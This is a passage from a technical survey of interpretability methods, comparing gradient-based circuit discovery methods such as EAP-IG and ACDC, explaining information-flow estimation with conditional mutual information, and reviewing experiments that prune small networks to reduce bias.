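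GIM assumes that a change upstream affects all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes false, and that the right estimate depends on whether the researcher wants to know the effect of one change or several.

Interactions also matter when researchers choose neurons to control a model. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjust which neurons they choose and how strongly they intervene on each, because the best choice depends on the other neurons in the set, including those in other layers. Across 12 tasks and three models, they could make a model perform the task by intervening on fewer than 0.1% of its neurons. In a ranking from a single backward pass, a neuron's score doesn't change when other neurons are selected.

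Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use gradients without any corrupted prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, works as follows:

1. Write several paraphrases of each example and average the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Differences in wording partly cancel out.
2. For the attention heads and the MLP in each layer separately, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients.
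3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its group point the same way across examples.

A component's score therefore depends on a pattern it shares with other components in its layer. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, the method performed about as well as or better than EAP and EAP-IG. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. Both models are small, and the method ranks components rather than edges. It also groups components by layer, so its scores don't directly measure interactions between layers.

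### The disagreement over EAP-IG and ACDC

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about EAP-IG than the MIB benchmark did. They used it to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence, with the same number of edges as the circuits they had found with ACDC. They then measured how often each circuit's top prediction was the right token:

| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same number of edges | EAP-IG accuracy, larger circuit |
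|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times the edges) |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

The paper's text gives ACDC's range as 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. That range matches the study's figures for a separate measure, how well the circuits' accuracy carried over to words of different frequencies. The gap between the methods is very large on either set of figures.

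The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC. EAP-IG could be the best method tested on MIB and still be worse than ACDC. But its MIB scores were close to perfect on some tasks, so its near-total failure on Pythia needs another explanation.

Part of the difference may come from the output measure. If the right token has a logit of 8 and the chosen wrong token has a logit of 4, the logit difference is 4, even if a third token has a logit of 9 and becomes the prediction. That is a failure under top-prediction accuracy. ACDC used KL divergence, which takes every token into account, so its search was better suited to this test.

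The benchmark's scores also depend mostly on large circuits. CMD is an area measured over circuit size on a linear scale, and 90% of that scale covers circuits with more than 10% of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 5% and were perfect from 10% upwards, its CMD would be only 0.07, about the same as EAP-IG's score on some of the multiple-choice tasks. Three of the four ACDC circuits in the table keep less than 10% of the edges, a range that hardly affects the score.

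However, EAP-IG's scores of 0.01 to 0.04 on the two-name task are too low for circuit size to be the whole explanation. They suggest that its circuits were already mostly faithful with about 5% of the edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the failure to disconnected edges, because they kept the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores without checking whether those edges formed complete paths. The copying task needs a chain of two heads. The first records which token came before each token, and the second uses this record to find the earlier sequence. A circuit that lacks the middle edge of this chain can't copy, even if it includes the edges at both ends. The middle edge leads into the later head's keys, where saturated attention can make gradient scores too low. ACDC is less likely to break the chain because it tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place.

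Hanna and colleagues give some support for this explanation. They found that circuits built with a greedy search were more faithful than circuits built by keeping the highest-scoring edges. They also removed any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge. Mueller and colleagues used either the highest-scoring components or a greedy search, depending on the method.

The comparison on Pythia also favoured ACDC in how it set circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose thresholds at which ACDC's circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, then limited EAP-IG to the same number of edges. Their version of EAP-IG may also differ from the one in MIB. They describe plain EAP as using a gradient with respect to a mask on the edges, so the integrated version may blend clean and corrupted signals at the edges rather than in the token embeddings.

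Neither study separates these explanations. A direct test would run both methods on the same models and tasks, build connected circuits from the EAP-IG scores, and compare the two methods' circuits at sizes below 5% using both logit difference and accuracy.

Researchers can also run EAP first and then apply ACDC to the remaining edges. Syed and colleagues found that this recovered the known circuit for completing Python documentation better than EAP alone. In Pythia-1.4b, starting from the larger EAP-IG circuit would leave ACDC about 11,000 edges to test instead of 80,581. But that circuit's accuracy was already down to 60%, and ACDC can't restore edges that the gradient scores have excluded, so the initial selection would need to be even larger.

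## Estimating information flow from correlations

Gradient methods avoid most patched runs, but they still need a backward pass from the output. Observational methods need only activations recorded without changing anything inside the network. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) defined one such method in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, mainly for brains, where researchers can record activity but can't calculate gradients. Information flow can measure the information a node carries about the right label or about a person's gender, and Venkatesh and colleagues later used it to choose where to prune.

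### Mutual information

The entropy of a variable M measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The sum runs over the possible values m. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If one value has a probability of 80%, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

The mutual information between M and an activation X is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of M:

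I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X)

Suppose M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a neuron is on in 80% of the cases where M is 1 and 20% of the cases where M is 0. The entropy of M is 1 bit. Once we know whether the neuron is on, one value of M has a probability of 80%, so the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.28 bits.

Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it covers every kind of statistical dependence, including dependence between uncorrelated variables. It also can't exceed the entropy of M, so an activation can provide at most 1 bit about a variable with two values.

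Conditional mutual information is what activation A adds about M for someone who already knows activation B. It equals the information from both minus the information from B alone:

I(M; A | B) = I(M; A, B) − I(M; B)

### Why the definition needs conditioning

Two neurons can carry information together that neither carries alone. Let M and B be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let A be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

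| M | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When A is 1, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true when A is 0. A alone therefore provides no information about M, and neither does B. But M is 1 exactly when A and B differ, so A and B together provide 1 bit. Adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons in the next layer, ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A), recovers M exactly.

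Venkatesh and colleagues' 2019 paper requires that information about M, once absent from every connection, stays absent. The mutual information between M and each individual neuron violates this requirement, because it is zero throughout the layer that contains A and B and nonzero again in the next layer. Conditional mutual information meets the requirement here, because I(M; A | B) and I(M; B | A) are both 1 bit.

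The definition considers every subset of the other neurons, because conditioning on them one at a time or all at once can miss information about M. If A is the exclusive-or of M and two random bits held by neurons B and C, recovering M requires all three neurons, so conditioning on only one other neuron is not enough. If the layer instead contains two copies of A and two copies of B, conditioning on all the other neurons gives every neuron a score of zero, because each adds nothing once its copy is known.

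With this definition, the 2019 paper proves that if an output depends on M, an unbroken path of connections with information flow leads from the inputs to that output. Oddly, the definition also gives B as much flow about M as A, although the network never computed B from M. The paper defends this by arguing that A and B have the same statistical relationship to M, so no method based only on observation could tell them apart. B is also a reasonable target for an intervention, because setting it to zero changes the next layer's result to A, which provides no information about M.

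### Node flow and edge flow

The original definition determined only whether a connection had information flow. To compare nodes, Venkatesh and colleagues measure the flow about M at node V as the largest conditional mutual information over all subsets S of the other nodes in its layer:

F(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S)

S can be empty, so a node's flow is at least its ordinary mutual information with M. In the exclusive-or example, A's value is 0 for the empty subset and 1 for the subset containing B, so its flow is 1 bit.

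A neuron in an ordinary network sends the same activation along all its outgoing edges, so the edges carry identical information. To tell them apart, Venkatesh and colleagues multiply the node's flow by the absolute value of each edge's weight w:

F(E) = |w| × F(V)

If a neuron has a flow of 0.28 bits and outgoing weights of 2 and −0.5, its outgoing edges have flows of 0.56 and 0.14. They describe this weighting as heuristic, reasoning that a larger weight gives the same activation more influence on the receiving neuron.

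The weighting makes comparisons between neurons less reliable than comparisons between the edges of one neuron. If someone doubles a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. The neuron's flow doesn't change, but the flow on each of its outgoing edges halves. The same applies to leaky ReLU, which Venkatesh and colleagues' networks use and which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

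### The number of subsets

A layer of n neurons has n − 1 others to condition on, so each neuron has 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets to check. Adding one neuron to the layer doubles this number. By the formula for conditional mutual information, the researcher can calculate all of these values from the joint information of each non-empty group of neurons, of which there are 2ⁿ − 1:

| Neurons in the layer | Subsets to check per neuron | Joint estimates for the layer |
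|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 4,095 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10³⁰ |

Each layer is analyzed separately, so doubling the depth only doubles the number of estimates, but doubling the width from 6 to 12 multiplies that number by 65. An intervention sweep grows much more slowly with width, since a layer of 100 neurons needs only 100 node ablations. Avoiding interventions therefore saves computation only in narrow layers, unless the researcher stops searching over subsets.

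The numbers would be even larger under the original definition, which conditions on edges. Two neighbouring layers of 6 neurons have 36 edges between them, which form about 69 billion subsets. Treating nodes as the carriers of information reduced the number of subsets to 64.

*On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) avoids the exponential growth by estimating how much information passes between pairs of neurons in consecutive layers. The computation grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width. However, the information between two neurons taken alone is zero in the exclusive-or example.

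Checking many subsets also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 32 independent tests had a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 28%. The real tests aren't independent because they share data, but they have the same problem, and the 2019 paper warns that a lenient threshold could make every edge appear to carry information. Taking the maximum also tends to overestimate the size of the flow when the estimates are noisy, and this bias generally grows with the number of subsets.

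### Estimating information with a classifier

Researchers have to estimate mutual information from a limited number of recorded activations. Venkatesh and colleagues train a classifier to predict M from the activations of a group of neurons, then measure its accuracy on held-out data. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain information about M.

Fano's inequality turns the accuracy into bits. If a classifier is wrong with probability e and M has k possible values, then:

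H(M | X) ≤ H_b(e) + e log₂(k − 1)

Here H_b(e) is the entropy of a two-valued variable with probabilities e and 1 − e. When M has two values, k − 1 is 1 and the last term is zero. If those values are equally likely, H(M) is 1 bit, so a classifier with accuracy a gives:

I(M; X) ≥ 1 − H_b(1 − a)

An accuracy of 80% means at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information. An accuracy of 60% guarantees only 0.03 bits, and 95% guarantees 0.71.

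The true information can be much higher than this minimum. Suppose an activation reveals M with certainty in 60% of cases and provides no information in the rest. Guesses in the other 40% are right half the time, so overall accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%. The formula then gives 0.28 bits, but the mutual information is 0.60 bits. A poor classifier lowers the estimate further.

An estimate of conditional information is the difference between two of these lower bounds, and that difference is not itself a lower bound. Call the activation in the last example B, and suppose that adding neuron A makes M completely predictable. The pair provides 1 bit and B alone provides 0.60, so A adds 0.40 bits. The classifier-based estimate for B is only 0.28 bits, so the estimate for A would be 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits, which is too high.

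The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for the true value. If adding an irrelevant neuron lowers a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 78%, the estimate is 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04. Venkatesh and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero.

Estimating each accuracy requires training many classifiers. They divided the data into five parts and, for each part, tried 25 random classifier settings with four further splits, which takes about 500 fits. A layer of three neurons has seven possible groups of neurons, and they measured each group's flows about two variables, the true label and a protected attribute such as gender. That makes about 7,000 fits for the layer, or 700,000 across the 100 networks they trained for each experiment. For a network with five layers of six neurons, the same procedure would take about 32 million fits across 100 networks.

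### The Gaussian estimate

For a faster estimate, Venkatesh and colleagues treat M and the activations as if they followed a joint normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The entropy of a normal variable with variance σ² is:

h = ½ log₂(2πeσ²)

If an activation X has variance σ² and its correlation with M is ρ, knowing M reduces the variance of X to σ²(1 − ρ²). Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the reduction in the entropy of X from knowing M:

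I(M; X) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²(1 − ρ²)) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Venkatesh and colleagues' printed version of this formula omits the minus sign, which would make every estimate zero or negative. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* gives it with the minus sign. Venkatesh and colleagues' own formula for several activations also has the right sign, so the omission is probably a typing error. After simplification, that formula is:

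I(M; X₁, …, X_k) = ½ log₂ [var(M) × det Σ_X / det Σ_MX]

Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the activations, which lists how each pair varies together, and Σ_MX is the same matrix with M included. The determinant (det) measures the joint spread of the variables. The researcher calculates the covariances once, and each group of neurons then requires only two small determinants instead of 500 classifier fits. The number of groups stays the same, so a layer of 40 neurons would still require about a trillion estimates.

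A correlation of 0.5 gives −½ log₂(0.75) = 0.21 bits. A correlation of 0.9 gives −½ log₂(0.19) = 1.20 bits, which is impossible if M has only two values. *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) derives a lower bound for pairs of two-valued variables that is exact when all the values are equally likely. It makes it possible to compare the Gaussian estimate with the true information for a neuron that is on half the time:

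| Correlation | True information (bits) | Gaussian estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 2.83 |

The estimate grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, while the true value approaches 1 bit. Both columns rise together, so the error would not change the ranking of these neurons, but it does distort ratios. The true information at a correlation of 0.9 is 3.8 times that at 0.5, but the Gaussian estimate is 5.8 times as large. This matters because Venkatesh and colleagues chose what to prune by the ratio of a node's flow about the protected attribute to its flow about the label.

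The formula isn't a general upper or lower bound. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) corrects an earlier claim that a given correlation guarantees a minimum amount of information. The minimum depends on how each variable is distributed. If those distributions are unknown, the true information can be arbitrarily small at any correlation.

### What correlations miss

In the exclusive-or example, M, A and B are uncorrelated with one another. The determinant of Σ_MX therefore equals var(M) times the determinant of Σ_X, and the formula gives ½ log₂ 1 = 0 for A and B together. Every conditional estimate is also zero. The true flow is 1 bit at each neuron, so the fast estimate fails on the example that motivated the conditioning.

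It can still detect joint information when the relationship is linear. Suppose M has a variance of 1, B is unrelated noise with a variance of 9, and A is M + B plus further noise with a variance of 1. A's variance is 11, and the estimates are:

- B alone: 0 bits
- A alone: ½ log₂(11/10) = 0.07 bits
- A and B together: ½ log₂(18/9) = 0.50 bits

A researcher who knows B can subtract its noise from A, so A's flow is 0.50 bits rather than 0.07. B's flow is 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43 bits, although B alone provides no information. Searching over subsets is therefore still useful with the Gaussian estimate, but only for information that a weighted sum of activations can recover.

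Calculating correlations separately for each value of M would reveal the exclusive-or, because A and B always agree when M is 0 and always differ when M is 1. But the formula Venkatesh and colleagues use combines all the data into one covariance matrix, where the two patterns cancel out.

### Run times

These are the times for the complete analyses with classifiers, including training the networks, estimating flows and testing the effects of pruning:

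| Data | Hidden layers | Classifier | Processor cores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One, with 3 neurons | Kernel | 8 | 11 h 34 min |
| Adult (census records) | One, with 3 neurons | Linear | 8 | 1 h 25 min |
| Adult (census records) | Two, with 3 neurons each | Linear | 28 | 2 h 49 min |

A linear classifier separates the two groups with a flat boundary, while a kernel classifier can use a curved one. The first two analyses used the same machine, networks of the same size and similar amounts of data, so the kernel classifier probably accounts for most of the eightfold difference in time.

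With the correlation-based estimate, calculating the flows and measuring how gradual pruning affected bias and accuracy took less than 2 minutes in every case. This figure excludes training the networks, and the longer times also include a separate test of pruning each edge, so the ratio between them isn't the exact speed-up.

Venkatesh and colleagues used only the fast estimate for their deepest network, which classified MNIST images and had five hidden layers of six neurons. They left out the input layer to keep the computation manageable. That layer has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and the number of subsets of the other inputs to consider for each one has 236 digits.

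### Failure on nonlinear data

On the synthetic data, the correlation-based flows led to erratic pruning results that did not match those from the kernel classifier. Venkatesh and colleagues had designed the data with a nonlinear structure. The protected attribute Z is 0 or 1, and U is a random number with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The first input is:

X₁ = 0.7 × Z × U + noise

When Z is 0, X₁ is only noise and stays close to zero. When Z is 1, X₁ spreads widely in both directions, but its average is still about zero. The correlation between X₁ and Z is therefore about zero, and the Gaussian estimate of their shared information is close to zero. But a large value of X₁, whether positive or negative, is strong evidence that Z is 1. If the noise has a variance of 0.04, guessing that Z is 1 whenever X₁ is more than 0.33 from zero is right about 78% of the time, so X₁ carries at least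 0.23 bits of information about Z. The linear classifier also did very poorly on this dataset, because a single cutoff can't separate values near zero from large values on both sides.

Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour to poorly conditioned matrices, in which small errors in the data or arithmetic cause large errors in the result. This happens when one neuron's activation is almost a weighted sum of the others, which makes the determinants close to zero. If var(M) is 1 and the determinants are 0.00020 and 0.00019, the estimate is 0.04 bits. An error of 0.0001 that reduces the second determinant to 0.00009 raises the estimate to 0.58 bits.

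Removing near-duplicate neurons or adding a small constant to each variance would make the calculation more stable. Neither would recover the information in X₁, because even an exactly calculated correlation of zero gives an estimate of zero.

On the census data, where a linear classifier worked well, the fast estimate led to similar trade-offs between bias and accuracy. Venkatesh and colleagues report that it overestimated the mutual information. Part of the gap may exist because the classifier-based figures are lower bounds for each group of neurons.

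### Other estimators

The Gaussian-copula method keeps most of the speed of the Gaussian formula but doesn't assume that each variable is normally distributed. It replaces the values of each variable with their ranks, converts the ranks to a normal distribution and applies the Gaussian formula. According to *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, the result is a lower bound on the true information, which would avoid the overestimates at high correlations.

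That lower bound can be far below the true value. In an example from *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit* (2017), Y is a slightly noisy copy of X half the time and an unrelated number near 10 the rest of the time. The two variables share 1.66 bits of information, but converting them to normal distributions and applying the formula gives 0.06 bits.

More flexible estimators compare the distances between neighbouring data points or train a neural network to estimate the information. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) cites earlier advice to use the neighbour-based method when there are few variables, and neural networks when there are many variables but only a few interact. For normally distributed data, the recommended estimator is based on correlations. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information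 Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested three classes of estimator on a wider range of data, including images, and found that each could outperform the others under particular conditions.

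## Whether information flow predicts what pruning does

Even a perfect measurement of information flow would not always predict the effect of pruning. Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples, then test how well the prediction works in trained networks.

### Two counterexamples

A neuron can carry a lot of information that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose a neuron's activation reveals a person's gender, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The neuron has a large information flow about gender, but pruning it doesn't change the output. Multiplying the flow by each edge's weight fixes this case, because every outgoing edge then has a flow of zero. This weighting doesn't help if the neuron has a large weight to a second neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The edge between them then has a large weighted flow but no effect on the output.

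A node can also matter while carrying no information. Let M be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let W be 0 or −2 with equal probability, independently of M. The output is ReLU(M + W):

| M | W | Output | Output after pruning W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

W is a gate that lets M through when W is 0 and blocks it when W is −2. W has no flow about M, because the two are independent. But pruning W raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. If M were a protected attribute such as gender, pruning a node with no flow about it would make the output much more biased. Mean ablation would instead remove all the information about M, because fixing W at its average of −1 makes the output 0 in every row.

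Trained networks come close to both cases. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts objects. They used patching to find which tokens affected the count and linear classifiers to find which tokens contained it. In the final layers, the classifiers could read the count from the objects' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the classifiers read the count poorly from the same tokens, but patching one from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. This middle-layer result is weaker than the gating example because the tokens did carry some information about the count, and a linear classifier may have missed more.

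A constant activation provides no information, but later layers may still rely on it. Some language models have exceptionally large activations that may work this way. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tests this by setting them to zero and then to their average. If only setting them to zero harms the model, they are acting as constants.

A small effect doesn't prove that information is unused, either. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction a classifier had used to decode a variable, then trained a new classifier on the altered activations. The new classifier matched the original accuracy in every case, so the information was still there after the deletion.

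### Data and networks

Venkatesh and colleagues trained classifiers on biased data and measured two information flows in each classifier. Accuracy flow is information about the true label, and bias flow is information about a protected attribute. They measured the bias of the output by how often someone could correctly guess the protected attribute from the network's prediction, so 50% means no bias.

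| Data | Inputs | Hidden layers | Edges | Flow estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | One, with 3 neurons | 15 | Kernel classifier |
| Adult, small network | 3 | One, with 3 neurons | 15 | Linear classifier |
| Adult, larger network | 5 | Two, with 3 neurons each | 30 | Linear classifier |
| MNIST | 784 | Five, with 6 neurons each | 4,860 | Correlations |

Every network had two output neurons, one for each class. Each row of the table is based on 100 networks trained on the same half of the data from different random starting weights. The other half was used to measure flows and the effects of pruning.

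In the synthetic data, the label is independent of the protected attribute. Two of the three inputs help predict the label only when the attribute is 1, while the third helps equally in both cases. A network that relies on the first two inputs therefore treats the two groups differently.

The Adult data comes from the 1994 US census. The networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. Venkatesh and colleagues kept 10,600 of the 48,842 records, chosen so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones. When they balanced the groups instead, the networks showed very little bias. The small network used education, age and weekly working hours, and the larger one also used occupation and type of employer.

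The MNIST networks separated images of 4 and 9 from images of 5 and 8. The protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. There were twice as many 9s as 4s and twice as many 8s as 5s, so a network's predicted class indicated whether the digit was probably odd or even. The networks had an accuracy of about 98% and a bias of about 65%.

The skewed datasets, Adult and MNIST, are a harder test than the synthetic one. A perfect classifier would have no bias on the synthetic data, but on the skewed datasets its answers would reveal the attribute about two-thirds of the time, so removing all the bias there requires losing some accuracy.

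### Choosing what to prune

The aim was to reduce bias while losing as little accuracy as possible, so Venkatesh and colleagues looked for parts with a lot of bias flow and little accuracy flow. They scored each type of part as follows:

- **Nodes:** bias flow divided by accuracy flow.
- **Edges:** the same ratio, multiplied by the absolute value of the edge's weight.
- **Paths from input to output:** the lowest edge score on the path.

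For example, a path whose edges score 2.0 and 0.4 has a score of 0.4, while a path whose edges score 0.9 and 0.8 has a score of 0.8. The second path is the better target, although the first contains the edge with the highest score.

They then selected the parts with the highest scores and shrank their weights together to zero in steps. Pruning a node meant shrinking all its outgoing weights. At each step they recorded accuracy and bias, which produced a curve showing how much accuracy fell with each reduction in bias.

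One control reversed the ratio, selecting parts with high accuracy flow and low bias flow. The other selected parts at random, but it was run only on the small Adult network, with flows estimated from correlations.

### Effects on bias and accuracy

On the synthetic data, pruning by the bias-to-accuracy ratio lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by 2 points. With the reversed ratio, accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that other edges, which carried more bias, compensated for the ones that contributed most to accuracy.

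The results on Adult were similar, except that the reversed ratio lowered accuracy quickly and raised bias only modestly. Random pruning produced a curve between those for the ratio and the reversed ratio. The random control is needed because damaging a network at random can also reduce its bias, by making its predictions less informative about everything. Pruning by the ratio did better than random pruning, but the comparison covers only one very small network.

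Pruning nodes worked better than pruning edges on the Adult dataset. In the larger network, pruning two nodes, which removed six edges, gave a better tradeoff than pruning the six edges with the highest scores. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that weakening a whole feature is more robust than editing individual connections. The edge score may also be partly responsible, since weighting the flows makes comparisons between different neurons' edges less reliable. Pruning paths gave about the same tradeoff as pruning edges.

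Pruning also has a natural stopping point, which is when the selected weights reach zero. When the researchers multiplied those weights by negative numbers in the larger Adult network, bias began to rise again.

The MNIST networks showed the same general pattern, but Venkatesh and colleagues had to prune more nodes, edges or paths in larger networks to get a similar tradeoff.

### Predicting the effect of a single edge

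In a separate test, they removed each edge individually and compared its flow with the resulting change in the output. A negative correlation means that flow predicted the effect of removal. Suppose three edges have accuracy flows of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and removing them changes accuracy by −1, −3 and −8 points. Removing edges with more flow causes larger drops, so the correlation is almost −1. A correlation of zero would mean that flow did not predict the effect.

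| Network | Edges leaving | Accuracy flow and change in accuracy | Bias flow and change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Inputs | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| | Hidden layer | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Adult, small | Inputs | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| | Hidden layer | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Adult, larger | Inputs | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| | Hidden layer 1 | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| | Hidden layer 2 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| MNIST | Hidden layer 1 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
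| | Hidden layer 2 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| | Hidden layer 3 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| | Hidden layer 4 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| | Hidden layer 5 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

A straight-line prediction from accuracy flow explains 59% of the variation in pruning's effects (the squared correlation) for the input edges of the small Adult network, but at most 4% in any layer of the MNIST networks. Several of the MNIST correlations are statistically significant only because each layer has 1,200 or 3,600 edges across the 100 networks.

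Information flow predicted the effect of pruning poorly in the last layer at every network size, including in networks with only 15 edges. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the two output neurons, which encode the same decision. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 to each of them. It raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which class wins, yet both edges can have a large flow. Removing one edge makes the neuron favor the class it is still connected to, which may help or harm.

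Some of the stronger correlations may come from the edges' weights rather than the information they carry. An edge's flow includes its weight, and removing a large weight usually changes more than removing a small one. None of the controls ranked edges by weight alone. The tradeoff curves are better evidence on this point, because the original and reversed edge scores led to very different results even though both include the same weight.

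A later paper, *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making* (Mahon and Venkatesh, 2023), reports that information flow also predicted the outcomes of interventions in a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself over time. This extends the result to another kind of network but does not show whether it holds across network sizes.

### Is network size the reason?

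Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the MNIST correlations are weak because removing a single edge is unlikely to have much effect in such a large network. But small effects do not weaken a correlation by themselves. If the three edges in the earlier example changed accuracy by −0.1, −0.3 and −0.8 points instead, the correlation would be exactly the same. The explanation works only if the effects become small compared with the noise in measuring them:

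measured correlation = true correlation × √(variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise))

If the noise stays the same, the correlation can shrink at most by the same factor as the effects. The width baselines roughly indicate that factor. With three neurons per layer, one incoming edge supplies between 33% and 58% of a neuron's input, and that neuron is itself one of three, so the edge accounts for about 11% to 33% of the layer's output. With six neurons per layer, the range is about 3% to 17%. Doubling the width therefore shrinks the effects by a factor of two to four.

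For edges leaving the first hidden layer, the correlation with accuracy flow was −0.51 in the larger Adult network and less than a quarter as strong, at −0.12, in the MNIST networks. Width alone can't explain this difference under these assumptions. The extra depth could have made the effects smaller still, but the size of the noise is unknown because Venkatesh and colleagues do not report how repeatable the measured effects were.

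In much larger networks, noise makes the effects of single neurons hard to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 such neurons. The median effect of one neuron on the loss was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest effect distinguishable from rounding error. When Mishra ranked single neurons by their effects on two separate halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. No importance score could reliably predict single-neuron rankings that barely agree between halves of the data.

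The MNIST networks had only 30 hidden neurons, so this result doesn't show that they had the same problem. But it suggests how pruning by flow could work on MNIST even though flow barely predicted the effect of pruning any one edge. When researchers prune many parts together, some of the noise averages out, so a weak relationship can become useful.

Several other things changed along with the size of the network:

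- **Data:** The MNIST networks classified images rather than census records, and 98% accuracy probably left few images close enough to the boundary for one edge to change the prediction.
- **Edges tested:** The analysis left out the 4,704 edges leaving the inputs, which make up 97% of the total. On the other datasets, input edges had the strongest correlations.
- **Estimator:** The MNIST flows came from the fast estimate based on correlations, which had failed on the synthetic data. Venkatesh and colleagues do not report how well that estimate predicted the effects of single edges on Adult.
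- **Layer position:** Of the 156 edges tested in each MNIST network, 120 left the second hidden layer or a later one. In the larger Adult network, only 6 of the 30 did.

How well a score predicts a feature's measured effect can depend on the layer, even when model size is fixed. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares a score that requires no intervention with the measured effects of learned features in one language model. The correlation was about 0.35 at layers 5 and 12, but 0.03 at layer 19 and 0.15 at layer 24. The scores varied about as much in the later layers as in the earlier ones, so a narrower range of scores does not explain the drop.

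The two Adult networks give a fairer comparison because they share a dataset and an estimator. From the small network to the larger one, the correlation for input edges weakened from −0.77 to −0.57 for accuracy but strengthened from −0.52 to −0.62 for bias, so there was no consistent decline. Because the larger network also had two more inputs, even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

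### An experiment that would isolate size

A cheap first step would be to recalculate the Adult correlations using the fast estimate. If they fell to around −0.1, the estimator would be a likely cause of the MNIST result. A fuller experiment could vary only width and depth:

1. Compress every MNIST image to the same ten inputs, so that the analysis can include the input edges.
2. Train 100 networks of each shape, with one, three or five hidden layers of 3, 6 or 12 neurons, and stop training at the same accuracy.
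3. Estimate all flows from correlations, which is fast enough for layers of 12 neurons, and check a sample against classifiers.
4. Remove each edge and measure the change in the difference between the two output scores, which can detect changes too small to alter a prediction.
5. Repeat the measurement on two halves of the data to find out how repeatable the effects are.
6. Calculate the correlation separately for each layer of each network, and compare it with the correlation for weight alone.
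7. Repeat the test with groups of edges of increasing size.

If Venkatesh and colleagues are right, the effects of pruning single edges should become less repeatable as networks grow, and pruning larger groups of edges should restore the correlation between information flow and these effects. If the effects remain repeatable but flow doesn't predict them, the problem is with flow or how it is estimated. Comparing wider networks with deeper ones would show which kind of growth weakens the correlation.

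### Ablating neurons in order of information

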